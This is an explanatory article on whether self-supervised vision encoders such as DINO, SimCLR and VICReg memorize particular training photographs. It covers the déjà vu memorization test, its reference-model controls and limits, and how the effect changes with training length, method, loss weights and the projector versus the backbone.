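# Do self-supervised vision models remember specific images and objects the way language models recall facts?

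## What is a self-supervised vision encoder, and what does it mean for a language model to recall a fact?

A self-supervised vision encoder is a neural network, trained on unlabeled images, that turns an image into a list of numbers. Smaller programs then use those numbers to classify photographs, outline objects or search a picture collection. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) describe one of the largest such encoders, with 6.7 billion parameters. They trained it without captions, mainly on images from public Instagram posts, including a selection of 1,689 million.

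Language models also learn without labels, from text, and after training they can state facts about particular people and places. It is an open question whether vision encoders store comparable information about particular photographs, buildings or faces. The question is awkward to state because an encoder produces no words.

### One photograph through an encoder

A photograph of the Eiffel Tower, scaled to 224 by 224 pixels, enters the network as 150,528 numbers, because each pixel has three colour values. Many current encoders are vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches and turn each patch into a vector (a list of numbers) (Vo, 2026, *From Pixels to Prompts*). With patches 16 pixels wide, the photograph becomes 14 rows of 14, or 196 patches. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and in each layer every patch's vector takes in information from the others.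 One extra vector, the class token, belongs to no patch and gathers information from the whole picture.

The photograph's embedding is the set of values the class token has after the last layer. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced an encoder called DINO, and the embedding in its small version has 384 numbers. In the largest DINOv3 model, it has 4,096.

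No single one of these numbers needs to have a meaning that a person could name. What matters is which embeddings lie close together, and the usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors u and v:

$$\mathrm{sim}(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed.

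The network computes a new embedding for each image, so anything it keeps from training must be stored in its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what each layer does. The small DINO model has about 21 million weights.

### Two families of training task

Training without labels requires a task whose correct answer comes from the images themselves. One family of tasks trains the network to give similar embeddings to two altered copies, called views, of the same image.

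Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, set out a well-known version, SimCLR. In their default setting each training step takes 4,096 photographs and makes two views of each, by cutting out a random crop, enlarging it, distorting the colours and blurring the result. One view of the Eiffel Tower photograph might show ironwork in a greenish tint, and the other a patch of lawn with one foot of the tower. The network turns all 8,192 views into vectors z, and for each view the task is to find its partner among the rest. For a pair of partners i and j, the loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) is

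$$\ell_{i,j}=-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}$$

where τ, the temperature, sets how strongly close rivals count. The loss falls when partners become more alike, and also when views of different photographs become less alike. The colour distortion turns out to be essential. Crops from one photograph tend to share the same colours, so a network could match them on colour alone. Chen and colleagues found that with only one kind of alteration the network could identify partners almost perfectly and still end up with poor embeddings.

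Pulling views together has a trivial solution, which is to give every image the same embedding. Researchers call this collapse. SimCLR prevents it by pushing other photographs away, and several later methods do without that push:

- *VICReg* (2021) penalises the squared difference between the two views' embeddings. It adds one penalty when any entry varies too little across the batch, and another when different entries vary together.
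- *Barlow Twins* (2021) also discourages entries of the embedding from duplicating one another.
- BYOL, from Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020), in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, has two networks. One learns to predict the other's output for a different view of the same image.
- DINO works in a similar way, with a "student" and a "teacher" whose weights are a running average of the student's. The student receives small crops as well as large ones, the teacher only large ones, and training moves the student's output towards the teacher's. Two adjustments to the teacher's output prevent collapse.

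The other family hides part of the image and trains the network to fill it in. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes the masked autoencoder, or MAE, whose encoder receives a random quarter of the patches, 49 of the 196 in the Eiffel Tower photograph. A second, smaller network, the decoder, uses the encoder's output to rebuild the missing pixels, and the loss counts errors only on the hidden patches. He and colleagues discard the decoder after training, so an MAE encoder in ordinary use also outputs numbers rather than a picture. The two families are no longer strictly separate, since DINOv3 combines DINO's view matching with predicting the features of hidden patches.

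View matching gives a reason to expect that an encoder will keep information about individual photographs. In *Unsupervised Feature Learning via Non-Parametric Instance Discrimination*, Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2018) made this idea explicit by treating every training photograph as its own class. They used ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs with about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories, but ignored the categories. A table outside the network held 128 numbers for each photograph. In *Parametric Instance Classification for Unsupervised Visual Feature Learning*, Cao, Xie and colleagues (2020) instead used an ordinary classifier with one class per training photograph, and it performed about as well as SimCLR.

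SimCLR has no list of classes, but the correct answer for a crop still depends on which photograph it came from. This matters most when two crops have no visible content in common. General visual knowledge can only partly help the network match a patch of grass to a piece of ironwork, because lawns lie in front of many things. Storing information about that particular photograph in the weights would reduce the loss further. In *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?*, Meehan, Bordes and colleagues (2023) note that training on crops teaches a network to associate the parts of an image with each other, and that some of those associations may be specific to one image.

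This is only a reason to suspect memorization, because good general features are enough to match many crops. BYOL and DINO also learn without having to discriminate between images, as Caron and colleagues note of BYOL. Remembering a picture would also help an MAE fill in its hidden patches, so the same suspicion applies to MAEs as to models trained to match views.

### Backbone, projector and how researchers read an embedding

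Most view-matching methods train a main network, the backbone, with a small extra network, the projector, on top of it, and apply the loss to the projector's output. In SimCLR's default setting, the backbone outputs 2,048 numbers and the projector reduces them to 128. After training, users discard the projector and keep the backbone. Either network's output could be called the "embedding" of an image, so a researcher testing for memory has to choose between them.

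Discarding the projector after training works much better than keeping it, even though it is the layer that training optimised. Bordes, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) found in *Guillotine Regularization* that this can raise ImageNet accuracy by around 30 percentage points. Chen and colleagues suggest that the projector loses information because training pushes it to ignore whatever differs between views. In one experiment, they randomly rotated training images to one of four orientations, then tried to identify the rotation from each layer's output. They succeeded 67.6% of the time from the backbone and 25.6% from the projector, where guessing would give 25%. Both layers had 2,048 numbers in this comparison, so the smaller size of the usual projector does not explain the loss.

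Researchers can't read an embedding by eye, so they mostly rely on two tools. In nearest-neighbour classification, the researcher stores the embeddings of a set of labelled images, embeds a new image, and assigns it a label by a vote among the closest stored embeddings (Caron and colleagues settled on 20). For a linear probe, the researcher freezes the encoder's weights and trains a single linear layer to map embeddings to labels. For the small DINO with 16-pixel patches, nearest neighbours gave the correct ImageNet category for 74.5% of test images and a linear probe for 77.0%. DINOv3 reaches 88.4% with a linear probe. Both tools remain standard, and *Two Global Crops Suffice* (2026) uses them.

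In both cases, the encoder places a new photograph of a leopard near other photographs of leopards, and the word "leopard" comes from the labelled set or the added layer. A high score shows that the embeddings separate categories, but it doesn't show whether the weights contain anything about one specific photograph or one particular tower.

### What it means for a language model to recall a fact

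Language model researchers usually define factual recall by the model's behaviour. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), the model receives a subject and a relation and must predict the matching attribute. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) uses the same scheme. It takes triples of subject, relation and object from the database Wikidata and turns them into sentences with templates.

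*Relation Before Entity* (2026) gives a simple case, the unfinished sentence "The capital of France is". The subject is France, the relation is "capital of" and the object is Paris. The sentence identifies the answer without containing it, so if the model produces "Paris", the connection must have come from its weights. If the prompt began with a paragraph about Paris as the French capital, the model could copy the answer instead. *Look Before You Leap* (2023) makes this distinction between tasks that involve copying from the context and tasks that require the model to know the attribute.

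A language model can answer a factual question correctly without recalling the fact, for example by guessing a person's birthplace from the sound of their surname. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) therefore excludes little-known subjects, wrong answers and answers that a heuristic could explain. It keeps an answer only if it appears among the model's top three predictions for at least five different wordings of the query. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) also puts each fact into five wordings. Its data include 1,662 buildings and nine relations, among them architect, height and completion year. For facts like these, the correct answer depends on both the subject and the relation.

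### What could count as a fact in an encoder

None of this carries over directly to a network that takes in a picture and outputs 384 numbers, because nobody can ask it who designed the tower. Its embedding of the photograph will reflect iron lattice and sky, but an encoder with no memory of any particular thing could register those from the pixels. To count as stored, information must come from the weights, go beyond what the pixels show, and be detectable from embeddings alone.

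*Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) tests systems that join a vision encoder to a language model, and treats answering a factual question about a picture as two steps. Given a photograph of the Perito Moreno Glacier and asked which country it is in, a system must first identify the glacier and then recall Argentina. The study excluded every case in which a system misidentified the subject, but 11 of the 14 systems still answered less accurately from the picture than a language model did from the name in text. A system can therefore identify a thing but fail to retrieve a fact about it, and an encoder alone is at best equipped for identification. It might distinguish this glacier from all others yet hold nothing that corresponds to "Argentina".

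An encoder outputs no names, but photographs contain shop signs, posters and captions, and the largest encoders seem to have learned something from this text. In *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026) printed 1,561 words, names and made-up words onto photographs and compared the resulting embeddings, after subtracting the effects of the background and of a scrambled patch in place of the letters. In the two largest DINOv3 models, 60% of 60 country names had their capital among the ten nearest of the other 1,560 items, compared with 0.6% expected by chance. The older DINOv2 models did no better than an untrained network. The researchers controlled for similar spelling, so it does not explain the result.

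This is much like completing "The capital of France is", but it falls short because the researchers supply the list of candidates and the query contains a subject without a relation. In one of the models, the nearest neighbours of "germany" were "berlin", "vienna" and "edelweiss", which suggests general association. Adding the typical offset from a country to its capital did not improve retrieval over the country name alone. Gjølbye and colleagues do not establish where the structure comes from, and it may simply reflect countries and capitals appearing together in the text within many images. They also found that printed names lie close to pictures of what they name, most clearly in DINOv3-H, but these were names of categories such as "tiger", not of individual animals or buildings.

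### Two meanings of "instance"

The literature uses "instance" in two senses, which complicates the search for stored content about particular things. Wu and colleagues use it to mean one photograph, while Siméoni and colleagues, who test "instance recognition" on landmarks and on artworks from the Metropolitan Museum, use it to mean one physical thing that may appear in any number of photographs.

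Suppose the training set contains a picture of the Eiffel Tower with a woman under a red umbrella on wet pavement. The encoder has image memory if its weights hold information that is there because this particular picture was in the training set, such as the link between that stretch of pavement and that umbrella. It has entity knowledge if its weights hold information about the tower itself that applies across many pictures, taken at different times and from different angles. The term "instance memory" covers both.

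An encoder could remember specific images without having entity knowledge, or the reverse. It might retain the umbrella photograph in detail but represent an aerial view of the same tower very differently. Another encoder might group all views of the tower together without retaining any individual view. A language model's knowledge of a fact about France is more like entity knowledge, since it should persist when the wording changes, much as knowledge of the tower should persist when the viewpoint changes.

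SimCLR's task favours memory of individual images over knowledge of the entities they show. When two different photographs of the Eiffel Tower fall into the same batch, the loss pushes their embeddings apart, as it would for photographs of a tower and a teapot. BYOL and DINO do not explicitly push the two photographs apart, but they do not pair them either. None of these tasks marks the photographs as showing the same object, so entity knowledge would have to arise from visual resemblance between images that training treats as separate items.

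## Can an encoder reveal the object in a training photo from its background alone?

A test for image memory has to find information that an encoder could only have learned by training on one particular photograph. Meehan and colleagues cropped a piece of background, such as a patch of water, from a training photograph, leaving out the main object. They then checked whether the encoder's embedding of that piece revealed what was in the rest of the picture. For encoders trained with VICReg, it often did, and more often than general knowledge of what appears near water could explain.

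Déjà vu memorization is defined by two conditions. The encoder must retain information so specific to one training image that a person can recover some aspect of the image from a part that does not contain it. That aspect must also go beyond what anyone could infer from correlations in the data. It could be an object's colour, shape or position, but most of the measurements concern the kind of object, because ImageNet's labels identify it for every photograph.

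### The test step by step

Meehan and colleagues drew three sets of photographs, A, B and X, from ImageNet's training images. They trained one encoder on A, the target model, and another on B in the same way, the reference model. They kept X out of training and used it only to read the embeddings. The test of a single photograph from A runs as follows:

1. For some photographs ImageNet includes a bounding box, a rectangle drawn around the labelled object. The researchers cut out the largest piece of the picture that touches no box. They skip the photograph if this piece measures less than 100 by 100 pixels.
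2. They pass the piece through the target model and keep the projector's output as its embedding.
3. They pass every photograph in X through the same model and find the 100 whose embeddings lie nearest to that of the background piece.
4. They take the most common label among those 100 as the inferred label and compare it with the true one.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 with the reference model, which never saw the photograph.

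They also swapped the roles, testing photographs from B with the encoder trained on A as the reference, and averaged the two sets of results. They used 100 neighbours, but any number above 50 and below the number of photographs per class worked about equally well.

Suppose the photograph shows a dam with open water in front of it. Training on A pulled the embeddings of different crops of this photograph together, including crops of the water and crops of the dam. If the weights retain some of that effect for this particular water, its embedding will lie close to the embedding of this dam. The embeddings of other dams, from set X, will lie in the same region. Only the link between this water and this dam requires memory, because both encoders have the ordinary visual ability to match this dam with other dams.

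Two details of the set-up affect how to read the results. First, A and B share photographs without bounding boxes, because ImageNet has too few images to fill two separate sets. An appendix explains this, but the main text describes the sets as having no photographs in common. The researchers tested only photographs with boxes, each of which belongs to only one set, so the reference model was never trained on a tested photograph. Second, the researchers used the projector, which people normally discard after training. Meehan and colleagues expected the effect to be strongest there, and in VICReg's backbone it is close to zero.

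### What correlation alone would give

Water also goes with dams in general, as it does with ducks, pelicans and otters. An encoder that had learned only this could sometimes lead to the right label. Meehan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a photograph of a black swan, of which the encoder receives only a patch of water. They write the probability of arriving at the swan through correlation as

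$$p_{\text{corr}}=\mathbb{P}_{A\sim\mathcal{P}}\big(\text{object}(A)=\text{black swan}\mid\text{crop}(A)=\text{water}\big)$$

Here 𝒫 is the distribution the training photographs come from, and A is one photograph drawn from it (not the set A). The formula gives the share of black swans among all photographs whose background piece shows water. This probability could be very high if black swans were the only water animals in the collection, and a correct answer would then be no evidence of memory. If the collection also contains ducks, submarines and sea turtles, the probability is low and a correct answer is stronger evidence.

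Nobody can calculate this probability directly, because no two patches of water are the same and the distribution is known only through samples. The reference model is a practical substitute. Meehan and colleagues count an association between two parts of an image as correlation if other encoders, trained on similar data without that image, would probably make it too. Otherwise they count it as memorization. Since the reference model has the same design and training as the target model, it should have learned the same regularities. It also helps control for visible hints that a bounding box may leave outside it, such as a shadow or a reflection, because both encoders receive them.

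The reference model may be an imperfect substitute. If it is poor at exploiting correlations, the test will count some ordinary inference as memory. In *Measuring Déjà vu Memorization Efficiently*, Kokhlikyan, Jayaraman and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this risk for their own simpler substitutes, which they compare with the best possible guess from the background. Three of the researchers behind the original test also worked on that paper.

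### Accuracy on the most confident cases

The 100 neighbours also provide a measure of confidence. If all of them are black swans, the vote is unanimous, and if they come from forty different classes, the winning label means little. Meehan and colleagues use the negative entropy of the vote,

$$\text{conf}=\sum_{c}p_c\log p_c$$

where p_c is the share of the 100 neighbours that belong to class c. A unanimous vote gives 0, the highest possible value. An even split between two classes gives about −0.69 with natural logarithms, and more scattered votes give lower values still.

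Among the 1% of photographs where VICReg's inferred label had the highest confidence, nearly 95% of the labels were correct. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would be correct 0.1% of the time. However, some backgrounds reveal the object, for example when the piece shows a basketball player and the object is a basketball, and such photographs can also produce a confident vote. The target model's high accuracy on its most confident cases therefore does not establish memory until it is compared with the reference model's accuracy.

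VICReg's target model scored far above its reference model. Meehan and colleagues measure this gap with a déjà vu score. At a confidence level of 20%, they take the fifth of the photographs on which each model is most confident, then subtract the reference model's accuracy on its fifth from the target model's accuracy on its own. If the target model were right on 60% of its fifth and the reference model on 35% of its own (invented figures), the score would be 25 percentage points. The two fifths can contain different photographs, so the score depends both on how much the target model has memorized and on how well its confidence picks out the memorized cases. The two accuracies are certain to cover the same photographs only at a level of 100%.

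As a control, the researchers ran the test on supervised networks and found a much smaller gap between target and reference than with VICReg. One might expect supervised networks to link backgrounds to labels more strongly, because they had learned to attach the correct label to altered crops of each training photograph. VICReg trained without labels, and the label could only enter through the photographs in X. The control also makes it unlikely that the procedure produces a large gap regardless of the network.

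### Sorting the photographs into four groups

An average can't show which photographs an encoder has memorized, so Meehan and colleagues compared the two encoders' results for each photograph. Each comparison has four possible outcomes. The numbers in this table are an invented example with 1,000 photographs.

| | Reference model right | Reference model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Target model right** | Correlated: 130 | Memorized: 160 |
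| **Target model wrong** | Misrepresented: 40 | Unassociated: 670 |

A photograph counts as memorized if only the target model, which was trained on it, leads to the right label, and as correlated if both the target model and an encoder that never saw the photograph do. It is unassociated if neither does, and misrepresented if only the encoder that never saw it does. Memory of the photograph can't explain the misrepresented group. Meehan and colleagues attribute this group to chance, and its size stayed roughly constant in all their settings.

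The same kind of luck must also put some photographs in the memorized group. If neither encoder had been trained on the photographs, each would be equally likely to be the only one that succeeds, and the two groups would be about the same size. The size of the misrepresented group therefore estimates how many photographs are in the memorized group by luck. In the example, subtracting the 40 misrepresented photographs from the 160 memorized ones leaves 120, or 12%.

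This subtraction gives the same result as comparing overall accuracy. The target model is right on 130 + 160 = 290 photographs and the reference model on 130 + 40 = 170, a difference of 120. The 130 correlated photographs appear in both totals and cancel out.

In the VICReg experiment, Meehan and colleagues found a memorized group many times larger than the misrepresented one, so luck can explain only a small part of the memorized group. The gap between the groups depends on the method and the length of training. They trained the models for up to 1,000 passes through the data, the number used in the original VICReg and SimCLR papers. For the supervised networks, the memorized group was only slightly larger than the misrepresented one.

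There is a good reason to treat the difference as a minimum. Suppose training on A raises the chance of a correct answer for photograph i from q_i to p_i. The expected difference between the memorized and misrepresented groups is then

$$\sum_i\big[p_i(1-q_i)-q_i(1-p_i)\big]=\sum_i(p_i-q_i)$$

Each photograph can add at most 1 to this sum, so a total of 120 requires at least 120 photographs whose chances improved, and more if the improvement was partial. For example, if a patch of water would lead to "dam" one time in five without training on the photograph and four times in five with it, the photograph adds only 0.6. The test also misses memory when correlation alone would have been enough to identify the object. An encoder may have stored the link between a particular court and a particular basketball, but the photograph will still fall into the correlated group.

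The total number of photographs counted as memorized is more reliable than the classification of any one photograph. Kokhlikyan and colleagues compared reference encoders trained with VICReg, Barlow Twins and DINO. VICReg and Barlow Twins had similar overall accuracy, but only about 40% of the photographs were identified correctly by all three encoders. A photograph that counts as memorized against one reference could easily count as correlated against another. Some of this disagreement must come from differences between the three methods, which Meehan and colleagues avoid by training target and reference in the same way. But a single reference encoder is still only one sample of what correlation can achieve, so a "memorized" label based on it is weak evidence that a particular photograph was memorized.

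### One photograph or several like it

Since image memory depends on one particular picture having been in the training set, the cleanest test would remove that picture, train again and see whether the answer changes. Kokhlikyan and colleagues set this idea beside a formal version of déjà vu memorization. They divide a training example z into two parts, v and t, such as the background and the label of the object. A predictor h tries to infer t from v with the help of the encoder f. The example is déjà vu memorized if

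$$h(f,v)=t\quad\text{while}\quad\arg\max_{t'}\mu(t'\mid v)\neq t$$

where μ(t′ | v) is the true probability of each label given that background. In words, the encoder leads to the right label even though the best guess from the background alone would be wrong. The alternative, which they adapt from work by Vitaly Feldman on classifiers, requires that

$$h(f_D,v)=t\quad\text{while}\quad h(f_{D\setminus z},v)\neq t$$

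so that an encoder trained on the whole dataset D succeeds and one trained on D without z fails.

An example can satisfy one definition but not the other. Suppose A contains three pictures of the same dam, taken from the same bank. Removing one would change little, because the other two contain the same link between that water and that dam, so leave-one-out training would not detect memorization of the removed picture. But water does not generally indicate a dam, so the reference model, trained without any of the three, would probably fail on that picture, and it would still count as déjà vu memorized.

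The two-model test cannot distinguish memory of a single photograph from memory of several related ones. Meehan and colleagues define memorization by comparison with an encoder trained "without this image", but their reference model is trained without any of the tested photographs in A. In discussing remedies, they mention that photographs of the same scene from different viewpoints are hard to find and remove from an image collection. Part of the measured effect could therefore come from small groups of related photographs. If a group shows one dam from several sides, the encoder's memory of it starts to resemble entity knowledge, which the test was not designed to detect.

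Kokhlikyan and colleagues expect the two definitions to give similar totals. The rate of déjà vu memorization cannot exceed the predictor's error on new data, and the leave-one-out rate equals its leave-one-out error. Classical learning theory predicts that these two errors are close for a predictor that generalises well. This theoretical argument covers overall rates and does not show whether any one photograph was memorized. Leave-one-out training would show that, which would require a complete training run for each photograph. Feldman's method needs only a subset of the training data, but it also requires many additional models.

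### Dams, spiders and badgers

The researchers also turned the results into pictures, which show more than a label. They trained an image generator, RCDM, on the photographs in X to take a backbone embedding and produce a picture resembling its source. To reconstruct a training photograph, they embedded the background piece, found its five nearest neighbours in X, averaged the neighbours' backbone embeddings and passed the average to the generator.

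The black swan was one of these cases. The process produced a picture of a black swan much like the original when given a patch of water from a training photograph, but only some kind of waterbird when the patch came from a photograph the encoder wasn't trained on.

"Reconstruction" overstates what the generator does. It never receives an embedding of the missing swan, and its picture combines what five other photographs have in common. If the picture resembles the original, the encoder must have placed the background piece near photographs similar to the original. Details such as the feathers and ripples come from X and from the generator. In the conference version of the paper, Meehan and colleagues rely more on showing the neighbouring photographs, which makes the source of the detail easier to see.

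Two photographs of dams, tested with SimCLR encoders, show the difference between correlation and memory. In one, the background piece includes part of a concrete structure attached to the dam. Both encoders placed it among dams, and the generator produced dams or something close to them from both sets of embeddings. In the other, the background piece shows only water. The reference model placed it near things commonly found in water, including a sea turtle and a submarine, but its neighbours in the target model were all dams.

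The yellow garden spider, which weaves a distinctive zigzag band into its web, gives a similar result. Among the ten photographs where both encoders were correct and most confident, seven background pieces clearly showed the band. Among the ten where the target model was correct and its confidence exceeded the reference model's by the most, nearly all the pieces showed only blurred background.

Meehan and colleagues chose these dam and spider photographs by a fixed rule, ranking them by confidence, rather than simply picking attractive examples. The photographs are still extreme cases from classes with a large gap between the encoders. The researchers also preferred classes without human faces, so they passed over basketballs, bobsleds and train stations.

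In some cases, the encoder revealed details that ImageNet's labels don't record. ImageNet has a single class for European and American badgers. In four training photographs of badgers, the background piece gave no sign of the animal, yet the VICReg target model placed the piece among badgers. The generated pictures also showed the correct species, which was European for two of the photographs and American for the other two. The reference model's embeddings did not reveal the species. For photographs of aircraft carriers, a plain piece of sky or sea led to pictures of a ship seen from the same angle as in the original, either the side or the front.

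These cases matter because the labels don't include species or viewpoint, so a link between a background and the word "badger" would not be enough to produce these details. But the evidence is thin, because the researchers chose the examples by hand, which they say was the only way to find unlabelled features. They took the 40 photographs in a class with the highest target-model confidence, looked for a visible feature that ImageNet does not label, and picked two examples of each alternative. They don't report how often the species was right across all 40, and four hand-picked successes are not enough to estimate that rate.

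Even taken at face value, the badger result suggests memory of a particular type of badger rather than an individual animal. The aircraft carrier examples come a little closer to memory of a single picture, because the same ship can appear at different angles in different photographs.

### How much the encoder contributes

The encoder produces only an embedding, and the label comes from the photographs in X. Both encoders use the same X, labels and voting rule, but only one leads to "dam" from the same piece of water. A consistent gap between them must come from their weights rather than X, because the encoders differ in little besides their training photographs. X does limit the test, since the vote can never return an object that X does not contain. Unlike a language model, the encoder doesn't produce the word itself, and whether its behaviour should be called recall is a separate question.

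A more serious limit is that the answer contains little information. A choice among 1,000 classes conveys at most about 10 bits, or ten yes-or-no questions. For the photograph of the Eiffel Tower with a woman under a red umbrella, a correct label might be "umbrella", and neither the colour nor the woman would count towards the score. The encoder may have stored those details too, or only a tendency to associate this pavement with umbrellas. Meehan and colleagues reply that they kept their definition broad on purpose, and would count recovering a colour as memorization if the result clearly exceeded what correlation would predict. They measured only the category because labels for it were available, so their evidence for memory of other details rests on a few examples, the badgers and ships. *Captured by Captions* (2025) makes a related objection to a version of the test for models trained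 on captioned images, pointing out that looking only for objects ignores spatial relationships and visual patterns.

The test also requires exact pixels from a training photo. Someone trying to extract private information this way would need those pixels, and may well have the whole photo already. Meehan and colleagues concede that text from a language model's training data is easier to find than the exact pixels of a training crop, but reply that they set out to demonstrate memorization, not to fully assess the privacy risk. That is a fair answer about memory, because the information is in the weights whether or not anyone can use it.

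This does weaken the example used to introduce the danger, in which someone queries an encoder with a person's face and learns where that person was when the photograph was taken. An attacker would most likely have a different photograph of the person, so the encoder would have to recognise the face in both pictures and then link it to the background of the training photograph. That would require both entity knowledge and image memory, and the experiment tested neither faces nor new photographs of the same object.

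In *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization*, Wang, Kaleem and colleagues (2024) object that the test is too closely tied to one kind of data and training. It needs labelled photographs from the same distribution as the training set, although the point of self-supervised learning is to do without labels. It relies on cropping, which not every method uses in training. It also assumes each image has one class, but people use encoders for tasks such as estimating depth or outlining several objects, where no single class applies.

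Meehan and colleagues also tried a version of the test that doesn't need bounding boxes. It uses the lower left corner of each photograph as the background, since the main object usually sits near the middle. Measured memorization followed the same trends with training length and training set size, but was slightly lower. The researchers suggest that some corners include part of the object, which allows the reference model to find the right label and moves the photograph from the memorized group to the correlated one. Such errors make the test undercount memorization. The corner version still needs class labels for X and for the tested photographs, so most of Wang and colleagues' objection still applies.

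The method also needs a second encoder. Someone who downloads a model trained on all of ImageNet has no comparable model trained without half the photographs, and training one on a very large collection would be expensive. Kokhlikyan and colleagues replaced the reference encoder with a simpler classifier that predicts the object from the background, which lets researchers test encoders that have already been released.

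## How does the effect depend on training, and do released encoders show it?

After VICReg had trained for 1,000 passes through 300,000 ImageNet photographs, more than 15% of the tested photographs fell in the memorized group and under 5% in the misrepresented group. Meehan and colleagues conclude from these figures that the encoder had memorized at least 10% of the tested photographs. Other training recipes give very different results. The encoder was also built for the experiment, whereas many users download encoders that someone else trained, often on far more data.

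### Longer training and larger training sets

The effect grows much stronger with longer training. Meehan and colleagues tested copies of the VICReg encoder saved at intervals during training. The déjà vu score at the 20% confidence level rose from under 10 percentage points after 250 epochs (passes through the data) to over 30 after 1,000.

The usual check for overfitting does not detect this growth. It compares the accuracy of a linear probe, trained on the embeddings, on training photographs and on new ones. A wide gap suggests overfitting. Between 250 and 1,000 epochs, this gap changed by only a few percent, while the déjà vu score tripled. One likely reason is that the probe receives whole photographs. When the dam is in the picture, a stored link between the water and the dam adds almost nothing to the classification.

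When Meehan and colleagues trained VICReg on sets of 100,000 to 500,000 photographs, the score stayed roughly constant as the sets grew, while the probe gap fell by more than half. A developer relying on the gap would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. The researchers suggest that memorization may therefore be detectable even for large datasets.

That extrapolation is uncertain because every encoder in the comparison trained for 1,000 epochs. The network saw each photograph equally often whether the set was large or small, so the largest set required five times as much training in total as the smallest. The comparison therefore shows that adding photographs doesn't weaken the memory of any one photograph if the number of passes stays the same. Developers with very large collections may make far fewer passes, and the experiment on epochs suggests that this would reduce memorization.

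### Training method, loss weights and model size

The déjà vu score varies about fourfold with the training method. Meehan and colleagues compared five self-supervised methods and a supervised network, all with a ResNet-101 backbone, a convolutional network of an older design than the vision transformer. The table gives each one's déjà vu score in percentage points at the 20% confidence level, and the accuracy of a linear probe on ImageNet's validation photographs.

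| Training method | Déjà vu score | Probe accuracy from backbone (%) | Probe accuracy from projector (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg | 33.2 | 55.2 | 40.3 |
| Barlow Twins | 30.5 | 54.4 | 33.7 |
| DINO | 14.5 | 55.7 | 26.3 |
| SimCLR | 10.0 | 54.1 | 44.2 |
| Supervised | 8.9 | 61.1 | 55.3 |
| BYOL | 8.0 | 59.4 | 54.3 |

An encoder's accuracy is a poor guide to how much it memorizes. SimCLR and Barlow Twins have almost the same accuracy from the backbone, but the memorization score of Barlow Twins is three times as high. SimCLR also scores far below both VICReg and Barlow Twins even though, unlike them, it is explicitly trained to push different photographs apart, which seems to reward remembering each one. Meehan and colleagues do not claim to know the reason for this ranking.

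An encoder with a low score may still have image memory. The dam example described earlier, in which a patch of plain water led to photographs of other dams, came from SimCLR encoders. The small difference between BYOL and the supervised network is hard to interpret because the table gives only one score per method and no margin of error.

Some of the differences between methods may come from their settings. VICReg's loss is a weighted sum of three parts:

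$$\ell=\lambda\,s(Z,Z')+\mu\,[v(Z)+v(Z')]+\nu\,[c(Z)+c(Z')]$$

Z and Z′ are the projector's outputs for two sets of views of the same photographs. The term s measures how much the outputs for two views of the same photograph differ, v penalizes low variation, and c penalizes entries that vary together. The original VICReg paper recommends λ = 25, μ = 25 and ν = 1, and Meehan and colleagues used these values in their main experiments.

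They then varied VICReg's λ. Memorization was highest within a narrow band of values and dropped sharply outside it, while linear probe accuracy hardly changed. The recommended value lies close to the peak, so VICReg's memorization in the table is near its maximum. Varying SimCLR's temperature had a similar effect.

Surprisingly, raising λ above 25 reduces memorization. A larger λ gives more weight to pulling the views of one photograph together, and this pull is the most obvious source of the link between a background and its object. The result suggests that the balance between the parts of the loss matters more than the strength of the pull alone. Developers could remove much of the effect by changing λ, with little loss of accuracy.

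Larger networks memorize more. With VICReg, the small ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 scored lower than ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, which had similar scores. Scores also rose from the "tiny" to the "large" vision transformer, but less steeply.

### Projector against backbone

All these scores come from the projector, which users normally discard. Meehan and colleagues repeated the test on VICReg at the backbone's output and after each of the projector's three layers. The target and reference models had comparable accuracy at the backbone and the first projector layer, and nearly all the memorization appeared in the last two projector layers. Someone who downloads only a VICReg backbone would therefore find almost none of the effect with this test.

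SimCLR's score, by contrast, was about as high in the backbone as in the projector, and its backbone showed markedly more memorization than VICReg's. With SimCLR's backbone alone, the researchers could find dams from patches of still or running water. They conclude that withholding the projector may not be enough to protect the training photographs.

They attribute this to SimCLR's projector having fewer layers, which puts its backbone closer to the loss. VICReg's projector is also much larger, with three layers of 8,192 outputs each and about 151 million weights, while SimCLR's two layers have about 5 million. This gave VICReg much more room to store links outside the backbone. But size alone can't explain VICReg's high score, because the supervised network had the same projector and scored only 8.9.

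A near-zero score for VICReg's backbone also doesn't fully rule out memorization in the backbone. The projector's only input is the backbone's output, so if the projector maps a patch of water to an embedding close to those of dams, the backbone must at least have kept enough detail to distinguish this water from other water. The link to the dam may be stored in the projector's weights, or it may already be present in the backbone's output in a form that a nearest-neighbour vote doesn't detect.

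Many users also fine-tune an encoder, which means they train it further on their own task. Meehan and colleagues took a VICReg encoder that had trained for 1,000 epochs and fine-tuned it for 20 more to classify the photographs it had trained on. The déjà vu score fell steeply at first, while accuracy on new photographs rose. After five epochs the score began to climb again, and by the end it was almost back at its original level. Since the fine-tuning used the same photographs, the later rise could be new memorization rather than a return of the old. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if a user fine-tuned on different photographs.

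### A test that needs only one encoder

Kokhlikyan and colleagues (NeurIPS 2024) assess encoders already trained on all of ImageNet. They keep the vote among nearest neighbours but replace the reference encoder with a simpler predictor. This predictor estimates the most probable label from the background alone, as their formal definition of memorization requires.

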